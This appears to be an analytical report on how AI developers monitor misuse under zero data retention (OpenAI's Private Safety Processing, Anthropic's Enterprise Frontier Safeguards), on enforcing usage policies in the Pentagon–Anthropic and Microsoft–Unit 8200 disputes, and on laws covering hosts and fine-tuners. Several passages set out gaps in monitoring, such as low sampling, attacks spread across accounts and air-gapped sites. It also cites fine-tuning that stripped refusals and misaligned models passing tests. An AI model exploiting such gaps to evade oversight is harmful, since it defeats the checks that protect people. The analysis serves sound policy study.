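OpenAI began a phased rollout of Private Safety Processing to API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide by the consultancy Convective. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper that month. The paper had evidently appeared by early November, when OpenAI's API documentation was referring readers to one of its appendices.

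Anthropic's system entered public beta on about 23 November, allowing business customers to keep prompts and answers on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). The beta worked on Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, with support for Microsoft's cloud still to come. Eligible organisations had to wait for instructions on how to start.

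Neither system is therefore open to everyone. For a customer without an exemption, Anthropic's 30-day rule still applies to Covered Models.

### How the two systems work

Private Safety Processing works roughly as follows for a customer with zero data retention:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account.
2. OpenAI's model answers each request, and a safety classifier checks the exchange.
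3. If the classifier refers the exchange for further review, or if OpenAI's sampling policy happens to select it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's storage. They stay there for 30 days, and the customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner.
4. OpenAI keeps an index that records where each item is, but no copy of the text.
5. Automated software reads related records together and looks for patterns.
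6. If it finds one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert, and the customer receives the full alert.
7. The customer investigates. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account, and the customer can appeal by sharing records.

Anthropic's system is similar. Customers can store the records themselves, encrypt them with their own keys and limit review to automated systems, in any combination. Once the prompts and answers have moved to the customer's storage, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partner keeps a copy. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen logins, or an agent that breaks into systems its user never asked it to touch. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security staff can pull it into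 the software they already use for other alerts.

On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google runs, the cloud company operates these safeguards and the data stay in its environment. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud company's staff can read the text. Under the ordinary 30-day rule, by contrast, Amazon's staff can read it.

| | Ordinary 30-day retention (Anthropic) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
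|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google where they run the model | Customer's cloud storage | Customer's cloud storage under zero retention |
| Who holds the keys | Provider; eligible customers can add their own | Customer | OpenAI and, if it chooses, the customer; reading a record then takes the customer's key too |
| What the software reviews | Stored prompts and answers | A rolling window of traffic | Exchanges that a classifier refers, plus a sample |
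| What the developer's staff learn | Flagged text, where Anthropic holds the records | No text; unclear whether they see the alert | Category and severity of the alert |
| Who investigates | Anthropic or the cloud company | Customer | Customer |
| What the developer can do | Restrict or close the account, or ask the host to | Probably the same, with less information | Act against the account, or withdraw zero retention |

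OpenAI also has an option, called Private Retention in its documentation, that keeps the records on OpenAI's own machines. The August preview described encryption with keys that only the customer holds. In the documentation, OpenAI promises that none of its staff will read the text unless the law requires it. OpenAI can impose this option on a particular customer by giving written notice.

#### What encryption does and doesn't protect

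The software that looks for misuse can only read decrypted text. The customer's keys therefore keep the records from OpenAI's or Anthropic's staff, but not from their software. Convective makes this point about OpenAI's promise, which covers "personnel" but not automated systems.

Customers mostly have to trust that the software sends out only what the developer says it does. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the design is entirely feasible but hard to verify, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Remote attestation could help by showing customers which software is running. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, argues for this kind of technical guarantee in the summary of a conference talk, but in *Improving Safety with Privacy* also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among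 the unsolved problems. For example, a safety team may need to change its detection software the day it discovers a new kind of attack, while a cautious customer would want to inspect every change first.

#### What the automated review could miss

Anthropic describes analyzing a whole window of traffic, whereas OpenAI stores only the exchanges its classifier refers and a sample of the rest. If every step of an attack looks harmless, detection may depend on that sample. Suppose an attack takes 20 requests, the classifier refers none of them, and OpenAI samples 1% of traffic. The chance of storing at least one request is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The chance of storing two or more, which the system would need in order to compare them, is less than 2%.

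The 1% is invented, since OpenAI's announcement gave no sampling rate. In a real attack, a classifier would probably also refer some requests for review, and OpenAI could sample suspicious accounts more heavily. The example only shows that a small random sample is a poor way to find connected requests. Storing less text is better for privacy, so OpenAI may have accepted weaker detection in return.

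Both companies also say that attackers spread their work across accounts. A provider that holds everyone's records can compare an account at a bank with one at a software company. That is harder if each customer's records are stored separately under separate keys. OpenAI's index might let its software connect those records, but neither company explained in its announcement whether the review compares different customers. An alert based on such a comparison might also reveal something about one customer to another.

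Products built on top of a model can make misuse harder to trace. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers, supported Anthropic's system, saying its customers' data and identities would never leave Cognition. Anthropic may then be able to tell that something is wrong in Cognition's traffic but not which customer is responsible.

### When the customer is the misuser

Sending alerts to the customer makes sense if the culprit is a thief, a dishonest employee or an AI agent that has gone beyond its instructions. The customer wants to stop all of them and can find out far more than the developer can, such as whether an employee was on holiday when the requests arrived. But the customer then has to staff the alert queue itself. A large bank already has people for this, while a small law firm might leave the alerts unread.

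The design works much less well if the organisation itself is responsible for the misuse. A company could get approval for zero data retention and then use the model to break into its competitors' systems. Under Anthropic's ordinary rule, a reviewer could read the flagged requests and Anthropic could close the account. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the Safety Case would go to the company carrying out the attack. The filters that check each request would presumably still block the most obvious misuse, as they do for customers with interim zero retention.

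Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw that interim arrangement in response to misuse. In its September announcement, it didn't explain what happens if a customer ignores a Safety Case, or whether Anthropic would know the Safety Case existed. On Bedrock, Amazon runs the monitoring and can suspend customers who break its terms, so it may be better placed to act than Anthropic.

OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert, and can act on them without the customer's agreement. Its documentation also describes "Safety Retention", which lets it remove a customer's zero retention for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then store whatever its classifiers flag and have people read it. However, it must notify the customer in writing beforehand, and a customer who was misusing the models would probably stop or switch providers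 before OpenAI had read anything. The provision is therefore mainly useful for clearing innocent customers.

An alert's category and severity are also weak evidence for closing an account. A security firm that tests its clients' defences could set off the same alerts as a criminal. The firm can clear itself by sharing its records with OpenAI, but confidentiality rules might stop a law firm or hospital from doing so. A dishonest customer could choose which records to share, though OpenAI should at least be able to tell from its index if some are missing.

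Few criminals are likely to take this route, because OpenAI and Anthropic approve customers for zero retention individually, and it is usually easier to steal an existing account than to set up a business that passes those checks. A company that works for a hostile intelligence service is a more serious possibility, since it might have real customers and a good reputation. Developers would have to rely heavily on the initial approval, and neither company describes its criteria in detail in these documents.

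### No detection rates

Neither company's announcement gave figures for how much misuse its system catches, how often it raises a false alarm, or how it compares with ordinary retention. Anthropic's report on the operation against 50 organisations is evidence that attacks across many sessions happen, but it doesn't show how many of them either system would find. Wells Fargo and other large customers have praised Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but mostly for keeping control of their data, and Help Net Security notes that the companies Anthropic consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers.

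The developers could measure this by planting simulated attacks in the 30 days of records they still hold from ordinary customers and comparing what each method finds. Detection rates in real use would be harder to establish. When a developer's own reviewer reads a flagged conversation, the developer learns whether the alert was correct. If the customer does the reviewing, the developer finds out only when the customer chooses to report back, so its classifiers may improve more slowly.

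### Copies outside the developer's own service

Whether these systems cover a copy of a model depends on who runs it. Anthropic's retention rule and the alternative to it both apply to Claude on Amazon's and Google's clouds. OpenAI's announcement concerns customers of its own API and doesn't mention the copies of its models that Amazon and Microsoft run. Those two companies monitor for abuse in their own ways, which may or may not include looking for patterns across requests.

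Misuse is even harder to see when a model runs in a customer's own data centre. Amazon promises that neither it nor the model's developer can see the customer's content in an AI Factory. The 30-day rule doesn't apply to most of the Claude models Amazon plans to offer there, because they are not Covered Models. It does apply to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which Amazon will offer in some places.

As worded, Anthropic's policy should apply there too, because it covers these models "wherever Covered Models are offered". In late November the policy listed only Anthropic's own services and the three large clouds, but Amazon didn't announce the on-premises version until about a week later, so the list doesn't show whether Anthropic intends an exemption.

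Amazon could still monitor for misuse while keeping its promise. Its software could read the records inside the building, store them on the customer's machines and send out only an alert that contains no text, over the AI Factory's link to Amazon's cloud. This would be much like Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock. It is unclear whether Amazon and Anthropic plan to do this. If they don't, a customer could run one of Anthropic's most capable models with filters and trained refusals, but only the customer's own staff could look for patterns of misuse.

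An air-gapped site, such as a government agency running Gemini on disconnected machines, can't send out even an alert that contains none of the customer's text. Monitoring software could still run there and warn the agency's own security team. Google could ask to collect the alerts when it loads a new model, but a customer that chose an air-gapped system for secrecy might well refuse.

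## Usage policies and the disputes that tested them

The developer's usage policy, the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do, largely determines what counts as misuse of a closed model. Two disputes with military customers have tested such terms. In 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after journalists reported that the unit stored intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two restrictions on Claude.

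### How a usage policy binds customers

A usage policy is a contract term, so it binds only those who accept it. A company that buys Claude from Anthropic accepts the policy directly. A company that gets Claude through Amazon must accept Anthropic's terms to use the model there. If that company builds an app on Claude, it has to include the restrictions in its own terms for the app's users. Each party can normally enforce the terms only against the next one in the chain, and Anthropic may have no contract with the person who misuses the app.

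According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's use of Claude was also covered by a policy that Anthropic's platform partners had agreed to. If military staff had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably have had to complain to a partner first.

A developer that discovers a breach can warn the customer, suspend the account, end the contract or sue. Suing is a poor remedy for most misuse because damages usually cover only the developer's own losses. If a police force uses a model for illegal surveillance, most of the harm falls on the people being watched, who are not parties to the contract and usually can't enforce it. A court can also order a private company to stop the misuse, but contract claims against the US government generally lead only to money. In practice, a usage policy mainly gives the developer a right to stop serving a customer.

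### What the policies forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish general rules and negotiate separate terms with governments. Amazon adds its own rules for customers of its AI services. The table covers the public rules (Anthropic's from September 2025, OpenAI's from October 2025 and Google's from December 2024) and what is known of the developers' terms for the Pentagon.

| | Weapons | Surveillance | Exceptions for governments | Ways to check |
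|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public: no designing weapons. Pentagon: no lethal autonomous warfare | Public: no tracking people without consent. Pentagon: no mass surveillance of Americans | Looser terms for selected agencies, including offensive cyber operations | Can review flagged use on its own service; cannot see the Pentagon's |
| OpenAI | Public: no developing or using weapons. Pentagon: no independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires a human | Public: no face-recognition databases without consent. Pentagon: no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | National security work needs OpenAI's approval | Staff with security clearances can check the Pentagon's use |
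| Google | Public: no general ban on weapons work | Public: no monitoring people without consent | Possible where public benefits outweigh harms; adjusts safety settings at the Pentagon's request | Not published for the Pentagon |
| Amazon | No lethal function in a weapon without human authorisation or control | No unlawful tracking or monitoring | None stated | Can question customers and suspend those who don't answer |

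Some of these limits add little to existing law. Amazon forbids only unlawful tracking, so an agency with legal authority to track people doesn't break the rule. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons likewise applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Anthropic's two limits for the Pentagon applied even to lawful uses, which is why the Pentagon objected to them.

Audit rights are the least developed part of these terms. The companies mostly rely on monitoring traffic on services they run themselves, and OpenAI's arrangement for cleared staff is the closest any of them comes to inspecting a customer.

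### The Pentagon and Anthropic

#### Two restrictions

Before its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had received clearance to support top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

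In emails to the Pentagon, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each ban. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, given how grave a mistake would be, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model might resolve the objection about reliability, but it would make the one about surveillance more pressing.

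The Pentagon denied that it wanted to do either. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the military did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. So the two sides disagreed less about the uses than about who should have the final say. Who decides matters most in unclear cases, such as whether collecting a particular set of records amounts to mass surveillance.

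Anthropic was willing to allow exceptions, but that offer may have made things worse. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said during the lawsuit that Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get one. If his account is accurate, the proposal was impractical for a military operation.

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the wording. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and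 the other that it was essential. Amodei refused on 26 February.

#### The designation

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws. It was based on a four-page memo by Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic and emailed Amodei on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

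The effects spread beyond the Pentagon. The Treasury stopped using Claude, and the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work involving Claude. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement.

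In court, the government described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. It said contractors could still use Claude for non-Pentagon work, and even as a general tool for writing military software, unless the Pentagon gave them separate instructions, as the law firm Wiley recounted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

#### Two rulings under two laws

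Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, sole authority over one of the laws. The courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
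| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Reason for the designation | Mainly retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's rights | Lawful because of the need to act quickly; any breach of the 2018 law was harmless |
| Result | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin, who had temporarily blocked the measures in March, found in August that they violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She noted that the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years and had praised the company throughout. Michael's memo said that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found no sign that Hegseth had seriously considered milder measures, as the law required. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

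The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government that didn't trust Claude could simply stop buying it. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act fast (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

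Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They accepted that Hegseth could exclude Anthropic entirely without studying every way each contractor might use Claude. They also found that he had excluded the company for refusing a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

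The two readings of the laws are therefore compatible. The findings about motive are harder to reconcile, because the judges looked at much the same events but disagreed about whether Anthropic's public statements had caused the designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

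Even if Anthropic wins its court case, the Pentagon might not return as a customer. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest by the end of the month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

#### Whether influence over a model is a risk

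For closed models in general, the most important argument in the D.C. Circuit's ruling concerns updates. Anthropic showed that it had no access to installed copies of Claude, and by late March the government had switched to arguing that future versions posed a risk.

The updated argument is that an installed model doesn't change but goes out of date, and the military will want its successor. Anthropic trains the successor, and training determines what a model refuses and how well it does particular tasks. A company that objects to some lawful military use could therefore build its objection into the next version. The majority responded to Anthropic's point about access that the Pentagon could not use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". It didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

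The government feared that Anthropic would do this covertly. Its lawyer Eric Hamilton told the California court that the company might go beyond raising objections and alter the software so that it did not work as the military expected (Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*). The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it, which should catch crude changes. But some of the repaired models in the fine-tuning experiments passed standard tests while still misaligned, so testing probably would not reliably find a restriction that a developer had hidden.

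Opponents of the ruling reply that the same reasoning applies to every supplier of closed models. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin concluded that Anthropic differed only in that the government did not trust it. A rival that accepted "any lawful use" could alter its next model just as easily.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent in the D.C. Circuit focused on the wording of the 2018 law. The majority read "manipulate" in a neutral sense, as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. Henderson noted that the word ends a list that includes sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions. She concluded that it covers only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing a restriction in its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept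 the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar argument in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, criticised Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital AI supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know in advance whether a tool will work. Lawfare, which covers national security law, also accepted that Claude raised some real questions about reliability from the government's point of view.

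The majority's point about updates is a good reason for a military to choose another supplier, or to ask for weights it can keep and retrain itself. It is a weaker reason for a label that also affects the supplier's dealings with other companies, because it applies equally to the supplier's competitors.

#### Terms other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI published its own agreement with the Pentagon the day after the ban on Anthropic. The agreement allows all lawful uses but adds the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons shown in the table. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the technical safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". Anthropic's bans had stricter wording, but OpenAI's cleared staff would be more likely to notice if the Pentagon broke the rules.

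Google seems to have kept less control, since it reportedly has no veto over lawful government decisions. The other companies that agreed in May to supply classified networks have published few of their terms, but Hegseth's order suggests that their contracts also include "any lawful use".

A presidential memo in June limited suppliers further. Constantin reports that it requires them to get government approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that US forces depend on. The requirement could complicate OpenAI's plan to control its own classifiers, since making one stricter might count as degrading the model.

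### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a vast number of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Much of the material was in data centres in the Netherlands. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

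Microsoft had already reviewed the Israeli military's use of its technology after earlier press reports and employee protests. In May 2025 it announced that it had found no evidence that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, but said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August reports it ordered a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

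On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled a set of services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial accounts, internal documents and staff messages, but had not read any of the ministry's content because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The records supported parts of the journalists' reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

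Microsoft needed journalists with inside sources to learn what the recordings on its own machines were. Its business records could show how much storage the ministry used and where, but not whose calls were stored there. Those records were enough to support a serious accusation that outsiders had already made, but probably not enough to prompt one. Microsoft could have learned more by opening the files, but a cloud company that did so on suspicion would alarm its other customers.

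Microsoft took seven weeks to act after the report appeared. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centres. Cutting off a cloud customer doesn't delete data the customer has moved elsewhere. Microsoft kept the larger relationship, including its work on Israel's cybersecurity. The case mainly concerned storage, and Smith did not name the AI services, but Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for its customers under similar promises of privacy.

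### What enforcement needs

A usage policy has an effect only if someone learns of a breach and can cut off the use, and if the developer or host is willing to lose the customer. Where the model runs partly determines how hard each of these is.

| | Public cloud | Sealed installation with a connection | Air-gapped installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning of a breach | Monitoring, unless the customer keeps its data private; business records | Perhaps alerts without text; some business records | Leaks, or inspections the customer allows |
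| Cutting off use | Close the account, directly or through the host | Withdraw the keys or licence for the whole site | Wait for a licence to expire, if it does |
| Losing the customer | Often one account among many | A large contract and months of installation work | Often a government |

#### Learning of a breach

In the public cloud, the developer or host can often look at the traffic, but the Microsoft case shows that a company may have evidence of misuse on its machines without knowing it. The large business customers that now store their own records are in much the same position as Unit 8200 was, except that software looks for signs of hacking and other misuse. It isn't clear that the software would recognise mass surveillance by a government agency, which might look like ordinary transcription and translation.

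Microsoft's method would still partly work in a sealed installation. Amazon's staff run the machines in an AI Factory, so Amazon would presumably know how heavily a customer used them and have its correspondence with the customer. Those records would show the site's total use but probably not what the customer used it for.

A developer has even fewer ways to check how an air-gapped customer uses its model. The contract could provide for inspections, but an intelligence agency would be unlikely to agree to them. The developer would mostly have to rely on a whistleblower or a journalist to reveal misuse.

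Asking how a customer uses a model can also be risky for the developer. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, one of its partners, about Claude's role in the US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael nevertheless cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic might stop its software from working. Developers that can't see how customers use their models have to ask, and other suppliers may now hesitate to do so.

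#### Cutting off use

AI companies can quickly cut off access to a model in the public cloud. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and Constantin reports that developers in India lost access overnight. The episode shows that governments can also use this control. A cloud company that hosts a model and earns money from the customer may want strong evidence before it helps the AI company cut off access.

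At a connected site, the developer can cut off access quickly, but only for everyone there. If one department of a bank breaks the policy, the developer has to choose between cutting off the whole bank and asking the bank to deal with it. With an air-gapped copy, the developer can refuse to supply new versions and wait.

Anthropic could not stop Claude from running on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Trump's February order required the company to cooperate during the phase-out, under threat of criminal consequences. Under the June memo, a military supplier may need the government's permission to enforce its terms against the government.

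#### Losing the customer

Microsoft ended a few services and kept the customer, while Anthropic gave up an agreement worth up to $200 million and then faced measures that threatened several billion dollars of other revenue. Anthropic was willing to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but Hegseth also threatened to cut it off from the Pentagon's suppliers.

Anthropic refused to accept the wording of a contract, and nobody has shown that the Pentagon broke the existing terms. Refusing to sign is in some ways easier than acting on a breach, because the developer knows exactly what the customer has asked for. Acting on a breach means cutting off a customer on incomplete evidence, perhaps in the middle of important work. Developers have more reason to avoid this when the contract is larger and the customer depends more on the model.

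A developer that lacks any of the three conditions has to build its limits into the model instead. In an air-gapped installation, trained refusals and built-in filters may be the only practical way to enforce a usage policy. But they are imprecise, because a request to transcribe a phone call doesn't by itself show whether a hospital or an intelligence agency recorded it.

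## Laws that bind hosts, modifiers and customers

Usage policies are contracts, so they bind only the companies that accept them. A law could apply to everyone who holds a model, but the main laws on frontier AI put most of their duties on developers. In January 2025, the US government wrote security rules for companies that store closed models' weights abroad, but it never enforced them and formally withdrew them in November 2026.

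| Law | Duties of a host | Duties of a customer who fine-tunes | Duties of a customer with a copy on site | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | None for the developer's model | Only above a third of the original training compute | Depend on what it uses the model for | Duties on model developers apply since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | None | None in practice | None | In force since January 2026 |
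| New York's RAISE Act | None | None in practice | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US export rule on weights | Security standards for storing weights abroad | None specific to fine-tuning | Same as for hosts, if it stores the weights | Never enforced; withdrawn in November 2026 |
| US export rule on remote access to chips | Licence to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | None | May need a licence for the processors | In force since 19 November 2026 |

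### The EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, develops it or has it developed and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. Providers must document their models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single arithmetic calculations).

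Amazon owns the infrastructure that runs Claude on Bedrock, so Anthropic needs Amazon's help to meet a legal duty and has to get that help by contract. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, developers keep the duties for a model when another company builds it into a product, unless they have explicitly ruled out distribution in the EU.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show they meet these duties. Its security commitments cover theft by insiders as well as outsiders and last for the whole life of the model. Meta refused to sign it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, but must still meet the duties in the Act itself. Amazon and Google can sign for models they develop, but their signatures don't cover the models they host for others.

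A bank that runs a sealed copy of Claude would normally be a deployer. Its duties depend on how it uses the model and are much heavier for loan decisions than for drafting emails, but they don't include protecting the weights.

#### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Under guidelines issued in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025), a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls such cases exceptional. Even then, the modifier's duties cover only the modification.

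Customers rarely know how much computation a closed model took to train. If they can't estimate it, they use a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below either figure. As a rule of thumb, training on one token takes about six operations for each weight in the model, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. Suppose a customer tunes a model with a trillion weights on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, for three epochs. That makes 30 million tokens, and

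6 × 10¹² × (3 × 10⁷) = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations

The threshold for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or 18,500 times the customer's total. Reaching it would take training on about 560 billion tokens. Even the lower threshold is 185 times that total. Reinforcement fine-tuning takes more computing because the model writes many attempts at each task, but it would have to take thousands of times more to reach the threshold for the strongest models.

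The threshold is a reasonable test of whether a company has built something new, but it is poor at detecting changes that make a model less safe. Freshfields explains that the Commission is looking for a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, which would need perhaps a two-thousandth of the computing in the calculation above. The Commission describes the one-third figure as indicative, so it could in principle consider other evidence, but a customer who removes a model's refusals this way has little reason to expect it to do so.

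Responsibility for a fine-tuned copy is less clear. When the original provider fine-tunes its own model, or someone does so on its behalf, the result counts as the same model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which would keep the copy within the provider's duties. But a customer who uploads a file to OpenAI's service is training for its own purposes on OpenAI's machines. Microsoft's service is even harder to classify because Microsoft runs the training, the customer chooses the data, and OpenAI takes no part.

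### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The customer in the example above would need more than 500,000 times as much computing to qualify. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

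SB 53's duty on unreleased model weights should apply to copies of a closed model at Amazon or in a bank, because the weights remain unreleased even if millions of people use the model. But the law mainly requires the developer to describe its own practices, so a framework could describe the developer's systems in detail and cover its hosts in a sentence.

The incident-reporting rules are narrower still. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks would probably not have qualified, and neither would a spy secretly copying a frontier model. The law therefore adds little to public knowledge of thefts.

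New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That wording could include a model that a cloud company runs in a New York data centre, but the duties still fall on the developer. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, written about an earlier version of the Act, found that it did not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class.

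Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it closer to SB 53, so a theft of weights that hurts nobody probably won't be reportable in New York either. Developers will have 72 hours to report incidents that do qualify. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the billions a stolen model could be worth.

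New York's law may still develop. The state's financial regulator will write and enforce the detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That regulator also supervises banks, which are among the most likely customers for sealed installations. It could ask developers how they protect copies at customers' sites, though its powers under the Act cover developers rather than customers.

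### US export controls on weights

#### The January 2025 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, published its AI Diffusion Rule in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, and BIS would refuse every application by default (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*).

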